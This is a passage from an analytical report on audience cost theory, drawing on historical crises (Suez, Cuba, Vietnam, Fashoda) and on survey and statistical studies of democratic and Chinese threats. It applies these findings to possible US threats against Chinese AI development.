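| 1956 | What Britons thought | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Give Egypt an ultimatum and send troops if it refuses | 34% | 49% |
| November 1–2 | Britain was right to take military action | 37% | 44% |
| December | Britain was right to take military action | 49% | 36% |
| December | Britain was right to accept the ceasefire | 53% | 34% |

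In August 1956, 59 percent of Britons approved of the government's handling of the Suez Canal dispute. On November 10–11, just after the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with the way Eden had handled the Middle East. Eden resigned in January 1957, mainly because of his health, and his party won a larger majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Mollet rose from 29 percent in July 1956 to 39 percent the following March.

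Few people in either country complained about the broken ultimatum itself. The Labour opposition attacked Eden for threatening and using force at all, and started doing so when he issued the ultimatum, well before he abandoned it. Fifteen Conservatives abstained in a confidence vote in December, but they had wanted a harder policy from the start. Snyder and Borghard conclude that most voters had disliked the ultimatum and so were content to see it dropped.

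The polls cannot rule out a modest penalty. Nobody knows how popular Eden would have been in November without the ultimatum. The difference between 59 and 53 percent could conceal a loss of several points, and the two figures come from different questions. Eden also had a respectable excuse in the American pressure on the pound.

It is also debatable whether Eden's threat was empty, since he did attack. Snyder and Borghard reply that nobody in Britain claimed the operation had fulfilled the ultimatum, and that in Tomz's experiment a retreat after some fighting reduced the president's approval more than a retreat from words alone. But Eden had decided to invade before he issued the ultimatum, and he used it as an excuse for war rather than a way to force himself into one. Suez is good evidence that voters can forgive a leader for stopping short, but weaker evidence on whether a reluctant leader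 could use a threat to bind himself.

Opposition to the war within Britain encouraged Nasser to resist. His adviser Mohammed Heikal recalled that Nasser had planned to go into hiding and lead a guerrilla war, but changed his mind after watching films of a mass antiwar rally in Trafalgar Square. This fits Schultz's own theory, in which a democracy's threats are believable when the opposition supports them. If an American president threatened a Chinese data center and the other party denounced the threat, Beijing could be similarly encouraged to resist.

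### Tehran, the Himalayas and Cuba

Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. President Jimmy Carter's administration at first rejected force, and 65 percent of Americans opposed even a rescue attempt. But by early April 1980, 77 percent thought it had been a big mistake not to give Iran an ultimatum within 72 hours. Carter threatened military action on April 17. A week later he launched a rescue mission, called it off before it reached the hostages, and never followed it with a military attack. In June, 74 percent rated his handling of the crisis negatively. He lost the presidency in November, though only 8 percent of voters said the hostages had been the main influence on their choice.

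Carter threatened Iran, did less than he had threatened, and then suffered politically, which looks like an audience cost. Snyder and Borghard think Americans were punishing him for weakness and incompetence, since the public had demanded tougher action before he threatened any. They found no one complaining directly that his actions toward Iran did not match his threats, but this is weak evidence because no pollster had asked about it.

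Carter had more success with another threat. He warned Iran, partly in private, of extremely grave consequences if it harmed the hostages or put them on trial, and he sent an aircraft carrier to the region. Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, then threatened trials and executions only in response to an American attack. Carter answered to the same voters in both cases, but he could deter Iran from doing something new and could not make it undo what it had already done. An American demand that China shut down a training run in progress would resemble the failed threat more than the successful one.

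Nehru may have been trapped by his own rhetoric in the Sino-Indian war of 1962, but accounts differ on whether he expected to win. He reportedly told a colleague that if he gave China the territory, he would no longer be prime minister. According to Slantchev's *Military Threats*, he knew that India could not win the war his promises were pushing him toward. Snyder and Borghard draw on histories in which Nehru and his generals badly overestimated their army, and in August 1961 he told Parliament that the balance of power was moving in India's favor. If he expected to win, he did not need an angry public to make him fight. The timing also supports Snyder and Borghard. Nehru ordered troops forward into disputed territory at the end of 1960, when, according to the historian Neville Maxwell, public interest in the border had died down.

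China's leaders seem not to have considered how a retreat would hurt Nehru politically. By one account, Mao Zedong took criticism of China in the Indian press as a sign that India's government was backing Tibetan rebels. By another, he believed that Nehru was using the border to distract Indians from problems at home. China's leaders today know far more about foreign democracies, but they would just as easily suspect a foreign leader of using a dispute as a distraction from domestic problems.

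The Cuban missile crisis offers better evidence that a leader felt bound by his own public warning. In September 1962, under attack from Republicans, Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said the administration issued the warning for domestic political reasons and did not seriously expect Moscow to do anything so reckless. On October 16, with the missiles in place, Kennedy ruefully told his advisers he should have said he didn't care. But because he had said he would not accept the missiles, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. A week later his brother Robert told him he would have been impeached if he had not acted, and Kennedy agreed.

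Snyder and Borghard acknowledge that Kennedy's circle worried about an unfulfilled threat, but call this a secondary concern. Some 70 percent of Americans had wanted tougher measures against Cuba before the missiles were discovered, so Kennedy would have been in trouble even if he had never given the warning. It is also unclear whose reaction he had in mind in October. When Bundy spoke of "audiences", he meant the Soviets and the NATO allies. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, pointed out that the warning had promised only that the United States would act, and suggested that surveillance and a blockade would count as action.

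Even a secondary concern could matter, and a commitment over AI could plausibly begin in the same way. A president whose critics called him soft on China might declare some development in Chinese AI unacceptable, confident that it was years away. If intelligence then showed that it had already happened, he would have made a promise he never expected to have to keep.

The warning did not deter Nikita Khrushchev. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had already told him that missiles in Cuba would cause a political explosion in the United States. But Khrushchev expected Kennedy to keep quiet about any discovery until after the November elections, by which time the missiles would be too dangerous to attack.

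An earlier American threat against China fits the theory even less well. In 1954–55, Chinese forces shelled Quemoy and Matsu, small islands that the Nationalist government on Taiwan held near the mainland. President Dwight Eisenhower at first kept his threats vague so that Americans who feared war would support him. When he wanted a stronger signal, he said publicly that the United States would use tactical atomic weapons as it would use a bullet. This caused an outcry at home and abroad, and in March 1955 he sent an admiral to propose that the Nationalists leave the islands. Beijing still backed down eventually. American opinion had made the threat more politically damaging to carry out, so audience costs can hardly explain why it worked.

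### Twelve crises between great powers

In *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), the historian Marc Trachtenberg studied older crises that involved great powers, at least one of them a democracy, and that ended without war. University course notes titled *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)* list twelve, from the Franco-German war scare of 1875 to the confrontations over Berlin and Cuba in 1958–62. Trachtenberg argues that democratic leaders avoid statements that would bind them, that opponents ignore such statements when leaders do make them, and that other factors explain the outcomes better than audience costs do.

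He chose only crises that ended peacefully. That excludes any crisis in which audience costs locked in both leaders, because in Fearon's model those crises end in war.

In 1898, a small French expedition occupied Fashoda, on the upper Nile, which Britain considered part of its own sphere. The British public was furious, and hard-liners in the cabinet wanted a firm stand. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, was more inclined to compromise, but he then published his government's uncompromising correspondence with Paris. Schultz treats the publication as a government tying its own hands, and he quotes observers at the time who thought Britain could no longer give way.

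Trachtenberg thinks that Salisbury published the documents to calm English opinion, which he had called "extremely overexcited," by giving people the facts. Instead, the documents set off a flood of speeches so vehement that he could not make even minor concessions. France withdrew. In Trachtenberg's view, it had irrationally forgotten that it was the weaker side when it picked the quarrel. Slantchev answers that publishing them tied Salisbury's hands whether or not he meant it to. Slantchev seems right about that, but Britain's huge naval superiority was reason enough for France to withdraw even if Salisbury had published nothing.

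The Moroccan crisis of 1911 comes closer to a deliberate attempt. Germany sent a gunboat to the port of Agadir to extract compensation from France, which was taking control of Morocco. The German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, tried, at least in a limited way, to strengthen his bargaining position by stirring up opinion at home. In July David Lloyd George, a senior British minister, made clear in a speech at the Mansion House in London that Britain might fight. Trachtenberg does not count the speech as hand-tying either, because British leaders wanted Germany to know how far it could go and were not trying to make their own retreat impossible.

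Germany accepted a strip of French territory in central Africa and gave up its claims in Morocco. German nationalists, whom Kiderlen had helped to rouse, saw this as a humiliating defeat, and by Trachtenberg's account the government suffered huge political damage. Slantchev takes this as evidence for the theory, since a leader inflamed his public and suffered when he gave way. But Germany still gave way, and the political damage was much smaller than the damage from fighting Britain and France together would have been.

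Slantchev also thinks that Trachtenberg's claims that leaders avoid binding statements and that opponents ignore them undermine each other. Leaders would avoid such statements only if the statements did bind them, which is the central premise of the theory, and it would then be strange for opponents to ignore them.

Both claims can be true if a leader sees his own political danger more clearly than a foreigner does. Snyder and Borghard cite psychological research showing that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, and to explain its behavior by its character rather than by the pressures on it. Khrushchev's conduct over Cuba fits this pattern. Leaders may also avoid public threats for reasons unrelated to voters, such as the fear of provoking the other side or drawing in third parties, which Slantchev himself mentions. Their caution suggests that they expect a threat to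 reduce their freedom, but it does not show that voters are the reason.

Slantchev is more convincing when he argues that there is little evidence that opponents ignored public commitments. In the Eastern Crisis of 1877–78, Britain threatened war to limit Russia's gains from its defeat of Turkey. Trachtenberg argues that British public statements did not matter, citing the Russian ambassador in London, who advised his government not to be provoked by them. But the ambassador could have given that advice and still believed that public opinion made it hard for Britain to compromise.

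### Two presidents and Vietnam

Trachtenberg next looked for historians who had arrived at the idea of audience costs independently. *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014) presents two studies, Trachtenberg's on Kennedy and Bronwyn Lewis's on Richard Nixon. Noam Chomsky had argued that Kennedy cannot have planned to leave Vietnam without victory, because his public vows to stay would have made leaving politically disastrous. Chomsky's argument is useful to test because he was not trying to support a theory of crisis bargaining.

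Trachtenberg compares this with what officials remembered. Roger Hilsman, who helped make Vietnam policy at the State Department, said that Kennedy did not expect victory and intended to withdraw even without it. Robert Kennedy said in 1967 that his brother had been determined not to send combat troops. He thought that if South Vietnam had been collapsing, the president would have arranged a coalition government there that would ask the Americans to leave. Both men may have remembered Kennedy too favorably after he died and the war went badly under his successor. Trachtenberg concludes that Kennedy had not committed himself to winning by any means necessary or to leaving whatever happened, and that he did not feel bound by his speeches.

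Kennedy said different things in public and in private. In October 1961 he told the journalist Arthur Krock that he doubted the "domino theory", the idea that the loss of one country to Communism would bring down its neighbors. When an interviewer asked him on television two years later whether he doubted it, he said he believed it.

Trachtenberg gives several reasons why such statements left Kennedy free to choose his policy. Because Kennedy was speaking to hawks and doves at home, and to allies and enemies abroad, he often said things that could support either staying in Vietnam or withdrawing. In one interview in September 1963, he said that the South Vietnamese would have to win or lose the war themselves, but also that an American withdrawal would be a great mistake. A president can also lead public opinion. In February 1968, only 24 percent of Americans wanted to begin a gradual withdrawal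 from Vietnam, but a month later 56 percent said they would approve of one if the government decided on it. Bad news from the war explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it, since support for a gradual withdrawal had reached only 42 percent by June.

Trachtenberg also cites a finding that Kennedy suffered no political damage when, after the missile crisis, he relaxed his demand that all Soviet combat troops leave Cuba. But Snyder and Borghard report that his approval fell from 76 percent just after the crisis to 66 percent by March 1963, partly because Soviet troops were still there. Approval usually fades after a crisis, and no one can say how much of the ten-point drop came from the relaxed demand. Still, the drop is close to what some of the survey experiments found for an empty threat.

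Kennedy died before he had to choose whether to withdraw from Vietnam, so his case can show only how free he believed he was to do so. Nixon did withdraw. In eleven televised addresses during his first term, he promised an honorable end to the war, meaning that the United States would fight on until South Vietnam was safe from a Communist takeover. Lewis judges that Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, privately wanted only a "decent interval" between the American departure and South Vietnam's collapse. American troops left in 1973, and Saigon fell in 1975, after the Watergate scandal had driven Nixon from office.

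Historians still disagree about Nixon's intentions. Larry Berman thinks Nixon sincerely meant to keep protecting South Vietnam with American military power, and Richard Betts, who commented on both studies, was only half convinced that either president was ready to accept defeat. But if Lewis is right, her case suggests that a leader can escape much of the penalty by delaying the visible failure. If a president let a forbidden Chinese training run continue, the harm from his retreat might not be clear for years.

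### A prime minister whom Parliament punished

The best example of a leader suffering for an empty threat comes from Victorian Britain. In July 1863 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, told the House of Commons that anyone who attacked Denmark's rights and independence would have more than Denmark to contend with. The following February, Prussia and Austria invaded Schleswig, a duchy ruled by the Danish king, and Britain did not fight. In July 1864 the House of Lords censured the government by nine votes, and a similar motion in the Commons failed by only 18. The Commons motion was very nearly a complaint about the government breaking its word, since it criticized the government for failing to maintain its declared policy of protecting Denmark and for lowering British influence in Europe.

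Jayme Schlesinger and Jack Levy argue in *Politics, audience costs, and signalling* (2021) that leaders are often unaware of audience costs, and that the open debate in Britain over Palmerston's threat made it less credible and helped it fail. A leader who does not foresee a penalty cannot use it to bind himself, and Palmerston stayed out of the war despite the penalty. Schlesinger and Levy add that leaders can learn from such an experience and change their behavior. If so, the episode gives some support to Schultz's selection effect, since each leader's punishment would make his successors more careful and later cases rarer.

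### Keeping one's hands free

*Untied Hands* (Reiter 2025) extends the critics' argument from public threats to every well-known way of binding a state to fight. It considers five: letting a crisis slide toward accidental war, making alliances and public commitments, stationing small forces abroad whose deaths would demand a response, appearing mad, and handing the decision to a computer. Historians have often explained Cold War policy in these terms. The small American garrison in West Berlin had negligible military value, but Schelling thought it deterred an attack because killing the soldiers would have forced the United States to respond. Reiter contends that governments avoided binding themselves in these ways, above all because of nuclear weapons.

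His explanation is compatible with much of audience cost theory, since leaders who are afraid to tie their hands must think that a public threat would bind them. But if he is right, leaders won't choose to bind themselves this way, and they seem especially unlikely to do so when threatening to strike another nuclear power's data centers.

The critics have therefore made a strong case against audience costs as a deliberate tactic. In none of these crises did a leader who was unwilling to fight bind himself with a public threat and win because his opponent had taken account of the leader's voters. The crises give more support to the idea that a leader's words can constrain him. Salisbury lost room to compromise, and Kennedy regretted a warning that he could not easily ignore. Both men faced an already angry public, and neither had meant to constrain himself.

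Clear ultimatums can be informative even without audience costs. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found that leaders who issued unambiguous ultimatums had almost always decided to fight already. In most other threats, leaders warned only of unspecified "grave consequences". This is roughly what Fearon's account of signaling predicts, since a leader who might retreat has good reason to stay vague. If an American president named a Chinese facility, a deadline and a weapon, Beijing should take the threat seriously even if it thought American voters would forgive him for backing down.

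## Whether democracies and autocracies differ

Voters can remove an elected leader at little risk to themselves, whereas people who try to remove a dictator risk prison or death. Fearon therefore suggested that democratic leaders face larger audience costs, and many later scholars treated this as settled. If he is right, a public threat from Washington should be more believable than one from Beijing.

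### The democratic advantage

Early statistical tests suggested that democracies signal their intentions more credibly. Eyerman and Hart (1996), in *An Empirical Test of The Audience Cost Proposition*, studied conflicts between 1945 and 1984 and found that crises between two democracies went through fewer stages of escalation than other crises, as if the two sides had understood each other sooner. Partell and Palmer (1999), in *Audience costs and interstate crises*, compared Fearon's predictions with the outcomes of militarized disputes and found strong support for them, but relative military power still influenced who prevailed. In Fearon's model, it has no direct effect once a crisis is under way.

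Neither result shows that audience costs were the cause. Two democracies might escalate less because they think it wrong to threaten each other. Elections could even make threats less believable, since voters who can punish a leader for backing down can also punish him for a bloody war. Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform*, noticed that targets should doubt democratic threats and resist them more often if elections mainly make war more dangerous for a leader, but resist less often if elections mainly help him show his resolve.

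Schultz tested this with the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, which lists occasions since 1816 when one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. He examined whether the target made any military response in 1,654 disputes up to 1980. Targets resisted democracies less often. In a dispute over policy between neighboring minor powers, for instance, he estimated a 43 percent chance that the target would respond militarily to a nondemocratic challenger and a 34 percent chance if the challenger was democratic. The chance was also 34 percent when a nondemocratic major power challenged a minor one, so democracy seemed to reduce resistance as much as major-power status did.

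The estimate is less reliable than it looks. When Schultz included disputes from the world wars, the advantage shrank enough that chance could explain it. Democracies may also target states that are likely to give in. To check for this, he compared how the same target responded to different challengers, which controls for any lasting tendency to give in. The estimated effect fell by about 30 percent, a change that could be due to chance. But this comparison can't rule out that democracies chose moments when a normally stubborn target was weak.

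Gibler and Hutchison (2011) offer another explanation in *Territorial Issues, Audience Costs, and the Democratic Peace*. Democracies rarely have disputes over territory, which matter a great deal to both sides and are likely to end in war. A democratic leader can therefore choose the crises in which he stakes his reputation. Schultz controlled for whether the challenger demanded territory, so this probably explains only part of his result. Even so, a country with settled borders can stay out of many crises in which its threats would fail.

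### What the opposition reveals

Apart from any punishment for backing down, democratic threats might also be more believable because opposition parties help reveal how much support the government has. Schultz argues that an opposition party competing for votes will speak out if the government threatens a war the country does not want, so a government with weak support cannot easily hide it from foreigners. If the opposition backs the threat instead, foreigners learn that the government probably has the support it needs to fight.

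Suppose a target at first thinks a threat has a 40 percent chance of being genuine, and knows that the opposition usually backs 80 percent of genuine threats and 30 percent of bluffs. If the opposition backs this threat, the target should raise its estimate to 64 percent. If the opposition objects, the target should lower it to 16 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a government can gain or lose credibility even if retreating would hurt its leader no more than before.

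Like a sunk cost, the opposition's support can reveal a president's resolve but cannot create it. A reluctant president would not bind himself to a strike by persuading the other party to endorse his threat. The two mechanisms may work together, since a party that endorsed a threat is well placed to condemn a retreat. Schultz's statistics cannot distinguish between them, because both would lead targets to resist democracies less often.

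### Disputes without threats

In 2012, the political scientists Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found that the datasets behind democracies' supposed advantage in making credible threats contain few real threats. They also found that the advantage disappears when only real threats are counted.

A dispute can enter the catalogue because a patrol boat fires on a foreign vessel, even if neither government has demanded anything. In about 27 percent of Schultz's cases, the challenger was not asking for any change. If nobody has made a threat, a target's inaction cannot be the result of one. The catalogue would also count a target as resisting if it moved troops in response to a real threat and then conceded a week later.

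Schultz had dropped the cases without a demand and found that his results did not change. But the theory concerns threats to use force if the target refuses a demand, and a demand alone is not such a threat. However, counting only real threats leaves fewer cases, so a modest democratic advantage could go undetected. Downes and Sechser's work is therefore better evidence that nobody has demonstrated an advantage than that none exists.

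### Estimates for each country

Most of these studies use democracy as a proxy for audience costs and then examine how democracies fare. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco instead estimated each country's audience costs from its behavior, without assuming which governments have the largest.

The study covers 179 pairs of countries that had been in disputes. For each month from 1993 to 2007, it records whether each country acted peacefully, threatened or displayed force, or attacked. About 95 percent of these months were peaceful. The study models each government as weighing the present and future consequences of each choice, and accounts for military strength, trade and wealth. Its estimates of audience costs are the values that make the recorded behavior most likely under this model. They depend mainly on how often a country starts disputes and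 how often it backs down once in one.

Every country had a positive audience cost, and democracies had larger ones than autocracies on average. But the link was weak, with a correlation of only 0.18 between audience costs and a standard measure of democracy, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. Having an international rival was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.32, and countries with rivals tended to have smaller costs. The table gives the average audience cost for six groups of countries. The unit has no everyday meaning, so only the comparisons matter.

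| Group | Average audience cost |
|---|---|
| Democracies and mixed regimes without rivals, with a directly elected leader (France, Brazil) | 17 |
| The same without a directly elected leader, but with a free press (mostly parliamentary democracies) | 17 |
| Democracies and mixed regimes with a rival (United States, India, Russia) | 14 |
| Autocracies with legal provisions for removing the leader (China, Vietnam) | 12 |
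| Democracies and mixed regimes with no rival, direct election or free press (Indonesia, Cambodia) | 11 |
| Autocracies without such provisions (Saudi Arabia) | 8 |

The gap in audience costs between the American group and the Chinese one is small. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters who face a dangerous rival may give their leader more freedom to retreat. South Korea's audience costs, for example, are about the same as North Korea's. If Americans come to see China as such a rival, they might forgive a president's retreat more readily than one would expect of voters in a democracy.

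These estimates measure something broader than audience costs as the term is used here. In the model, a country incurs the cost whenever it stands down while its opponent continues, even if it never made a threat, and the cost includes damage to its reputation abroad. A government that was stubborn for reasons the model leaves out might appear to fear its public. The figures also end in 2007, before China's present leader took power. They come from a monthly version of the same catalogue of disputes, so many of the underlying incidents may have involved no explicit threat.

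Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco also used the model to estimate what would happen if a country's audience costs rose. As Fearon's theory predicts, the country would become less likely to back down in 78 percent of cases, and its opponent would become more likely to back down in 75 percent. The country would also start more disputes in 81 percent of cases, because it could expect to win them. Its opponents would usually start fewer, so the overall effect would be more peace in about two thirds of cases and less in the rest. For example, raising Lebanon's audience costs in its conflict with Israel made their disputes last three to four months longer in the model.

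### How a dictator's colleagues can punish him

If autocrats face audience costs at all, somebody has to be able to impose them. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that in many autocracies this somebody is the small group of officials around the leader. Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, who later tested part of the idea in China, summarize it as three conditions:

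1. People inside the country have some means of punishing the leader.
2. They disapprove when he backs down from a threat.
3. Foreign governments can see that he might be punished.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. Officials might all be glad to join a plot that was sure to succeed, but none of them wants to plot alone. They need to learn what their colleagues think, and a leader who runs the secret police can stop them from finding out. They also need to expect to keep their positions under a new leader. Officials who owe everything they have to the present leader are safer if that leader stays, even a bad one.

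The Soviet Union after Stalin met these requirements. Nikita Khrushchev did not control the KGB, the Soviet secret police, and the officials who removed him in 1964 acted only after securing its cooperation and majorities in the party's leading bodies. Nearly all other top officials kept their posts afterward. Foreigners could also see that his position was shaky. In 1963, months after he withdrew the missiles from Cuba, the London *Times* reported that he was facing a crisis at home. His removal shows that Soviet officials could dismiss their leader. It is weaker evidence that they would do so over a retreat, since he stayed in office for two years after the missile crisis.

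In North Korea, Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of the 26 members of the Politburo, the ruling party's top committee, and filled senior posts with relatives, so foreign governments had no reason to think his colleagues would punish him for an empty threat.

Weeks therefore expected threats from most stable autocracies to be as believable as those from democracies. These autocracies include single-party states, military juntas and monarchies in which the royal family rules together. Weeks expected less believable threats from personalist regimes, in which one person controls appointments and the security services, and from monarchs who rule without their relatives. Threats from new or unstable governments, even democratic ones, should also be less believable, because foreigners cannot yet tell whether anybody can hold their leaders to account.

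She tested this with the measure Schultz had used, military resistance by the target, in disputes from 1946 to 1999. Like him, she found that democracies met less resistance than all other governments taken as one group. When she separated governments by type, a few types accounted for most of the difference. The table shows her estimates after allowing for military power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute.

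| Government making the challenge | Chance that the target resists |
|---|---|
| Established democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party state | about 27% |
| Monarchy ruled by a family | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

The figure for military regimes is uncertain enough that they may do as well as democracies. The pattern held when Weeks left out the Soviet Union, China, the United States and several other countries that were often in conflict, so no one of them produced it. The pattern is also hard for Schultz's explanation to account for, because single-party states normally ban opposition parties, yet targets resisted these states no more than they resisted democracies.

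Downes and Sechser's objection applies to Weeks as much as to Schultz. If most of the recorded disputes involved no real threat, low resistance to single-party states does not show that targets believed their threats. Targets may also stand up to personalist rulers for some other reason, for example because those rulers start more disputes in which they have little at stake. Weeks's results are most useful as a warning against comparing democracies with "autocracies" as though all autocrats were equally secure.

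Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found a similar pattern, though they used neither regime type nor resistance to estimate audience costs. Personalist leaders had smaller audience costs than democratic leaders. Civilian regimes in which party officials share power had somewhat larger costs than democracies, but that difference could be due to chance.

### What the Chinese public punishes

Weeks assumed that autocratic audiences dislike a retreat as much as democratic ones do. Li and Chen tested this assumption by repeating Tomz's experiment in China with the Chinese government in place of the American president. In 2014 they surveyed 3,261 adults from an online panel in two waves.

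In China, an empty verbal threat raised disapproval by 12 percentage points, compared with 16 in Tomz's American survey. The Chinese increase was 14 points in the larger survey wave but only about 6 in the smaller one, where chance could explain it. Most of the Americans who disapproved because of the empty threat would otherwise have approved of the president. In China, most would otherwise have been neutral, and the government kept nearly all its supporters.

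The two publics reacted more differently when the government went beyond words:

| What the government did before backing down | Rise in disapproval, China | Rise in disapproval, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened force | 12 points | 16 points |
| Displayed force | 7.5 points | 16 points |
| Used force without casualties | 6.8 points | 23 points |
| Used force and lost soldiers | 13 points | 32 points |

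In Fearon's model, the penalty must grow as a crisis escalates. But in this survey, a Chinese leader who moved ships or troops before backing down was penalized slightly less than one who had only talked. Li and Chen suggest that people gave the government credit for showing its strength. If they are right, a Chinese government that wanted to back out of a threat could reduce the penalty with a show of force, even one that achieved nothing.

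American respondents could picture many foreign interventions by their own country, whereas Chinese policy officially opposes intervening abroad. Li and Chen therefore ran another experiment in 2015, in which 2,114 people read about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Disapproval was 7 points higher when China promised troops and sent none than when it never volunteered, and 10 points higher when it sent troops and withdrew them halfway. Among those who explained why they disapproved of either retreat, 62 percent mentioned China's reputation or credibility abroad. The answers suggest that many Chinese citizens mind when their government breaks its word, although the experiment tested a promise to help rather than a threat.

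Respondents were younger, better educated and more urban than the country as a whole. Some may also have hesitated to criticize the government, which would make the true penalty larger than the survey found. But 41 percent of those in the 2014 experiments did express disapproval.

Li and Chen were surprised that Communist Party members seemed to impose a smaller penalty than nonmembers, at 6 points against 11. They think this casts doubt on the idea that party insiders hold leaders to account, but that seems premature. Only 161 party members read about a government that stayed out, so a gap this size could easily be due to chance. Hardly any of the party's tens of millions of members could take part in removing a leader, and the few dozen officials who might do so don't answer online surveys.

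### Bluster and ways out

A Chinese leader can avoid much of the penalty by keeping his threats vague. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), by Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe, reports two survey experiments in China on the country's territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical crisis and the other reminded people of selected recent events. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of bluster, which is Weiss and Dafoe's term for vague threats that come to nothing.

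By contrast, Americans in Trager and Vavreck's experiment punished leaders for vague threats too. If a Chinese leader can gain support at home by making vague threats, he has reason to make them whether or not he means to act, so foreign governments should learn little from them. An explicit threat of force would be more informative, partly because he could please the same people more easily with a vague one.

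A Chinese leader also has several ways to retreat after a clear threat. In *Can China Back Down*, Quek and Johnston (2017) described a hypothetical conflict with Japan to Chinese respondents in 2015 and tested ways to calm a public that wanted to fight: threatening economic sanctions instead, accepting United Nations mediation, describing China as a peaceful nation, or stressing what a war would do to the economy. The results suggest that any of these might reduce opposition to backing down. American presidents have similar excuses, but a Chinese leader can also keep rival politicians from disputing them on television.

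American military threats had the opposite effect in that experiment, and may make the Chinese public more hostile to a compromise. A president who answered a Chinese ultimatum with one of his own could therefore make it harder for Beijing to abandon a commitment it would otherwise have dropped easily. Quek and Johnston note that Chinese leaders may prefer to keep their freedom of action in a crisis. Reiter found the same preference among Cold War governments.

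### Protests that a government could have stopped

Disapproval can hurt a leader who faces no election only if people act on it. Li and Chen asked respondents who disapproved of a retreat how they would express their disapproval, and just over half said they would forward critical posts online. Chinese censors tolerate much online criticism but remove posts that might bring people onto the streets, which suggests that the government fears protest more than online criticism.

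*Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) argues that this fear lets an autocrat tie his hands. Street protests against a foreign country can turn against the government at home, and suppressing them is damaging once they have begun. A leader who allows them therefore takes a risk, which grows if he then makes concessions to the country they are denouncing. Foreign governments can see the protests and conclude that he would find it hard to back down. If he stops people from gathering, they can conclude that he is leaving room for compromise.

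The Chinese government handled protests differently in two crises with the United States. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three people. The government let students besiege the American embassy in Beijing and throw stones at it for several days. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane off the coast of China, killing the Chinese pilot. This time the government kept protesters off the streets. It released the American crew after eleven days in return for a letter in which the United States said it was very sorry.

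The outcomes fit Weiss's argument, although two cases that differed in many other ways cannot prove it. A protest also signals resolve only if the government partly controls it, because a fully controlled protest poses no danger to the government, and a protest beyond its control is not a signal it chose to send. American officials watching a crowd in Beijing would have to judge how far the authorities could calm it.

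### How censorship cuts both ways

Slantchev's model of the media implies that control of the news makes it easier for a leader to escape an audience cost. In the running example, a threat binds a leader only if his expected audience cost is above 2. Suppose the cost would be 3 if the public learned of his retreat, but his censors have a 50 percent chance of hiding it. His expected cost is then 1.5, so the threat no longer binds him. It would bind him only if the chance of hiding the retreat were below one third.

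The same control over the news can make a threat more informative. A democratic president cannot stop newspapers from reporting a crisis, so observers learn little from the fact that they do. A Chinese leader usually can, so if he fills the evening news with a foreign insult he could have kept quiet, he is choosing to make a later concession more embarrassing. Censorship also does little to protect him from other senior officials, who will know about a broken threat whatever the newspapers print.

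Foreign governments may suspect that such publicity has another purpose. *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs* (Chubb, 2023) examines why autocracies sometimes publicize diplomatic embarrassments to their own citizens, as China did when it lost an international arbitration over the South China Sea in 2016. They may want to frighten foreigners, but they may also want to rally supporters, distract people from other problems or let them vent their anger harmlessly. Beijing would also have good reason to tell other governments that popular nationalism limits its room for compromise, whether or not this was true. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that Beijing often does so, despite its extensive means of controlling public opinion.

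At least some foreign experts take the claim seriously. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 specialists in international affairs from nine countries. The specialists first considered a hypothetical crisis that the governments were handling privately, and then learned how the Chinese public was reacting. American experts were at first the most confident that China would back down. After hearing about Chinese opinion, the American, British and Australian experts were more likely than the Asian experts to raise their estimates of China's resolve.

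The theory requires this, and it fits Takei and colleagues' finding that Americans expect a dictator's public to punish an empty threat. But believing in China's resolve did not make the experts more willing to give way. According to *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, the publicity was more likely to make them approve a military response and stand firm than to make them cautious. Experts who spoke Chinese were less likely to be provoked by it, though they favored tougher policies to begin with.

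Ordinary people abroad may judge China's resolve partly by how they feel about the country. Chubb (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings*, analyzed a survey of 13,051 people in 11 countries. Those who thought China was stronger also tended to think it was more resolved, but dislike of China predicted perceived resolve about as strongly. People who dislike China may therefore be the most likely to believe its threats and also the least willing to yield to them.

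### A leader who dominates his party

Many analysts say that Xi Jinping has replaced China's collective leadership with his own rule. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as head of the party. He has also removed senior generals, including some he had promoted. If these analysts are right, China has moved from the single-party group in Weeks's table toward the personalist group, whose threats are resisted nearly twice as often. Officials who owe their careers to Xi and cannot safely sound out their colleagues cannot punish him for an empty threat.

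Weeks's categories may not fit Xi. The party still has formal procedures for replacing its leader, and repeated purges may mean both that he has rivals and that he can defeat them. Outsiders can hardly tell how secure he is. Under her third condition, this uncertainty itself weakens his threats, because a foreign government will not count on a penalty it cannot see.

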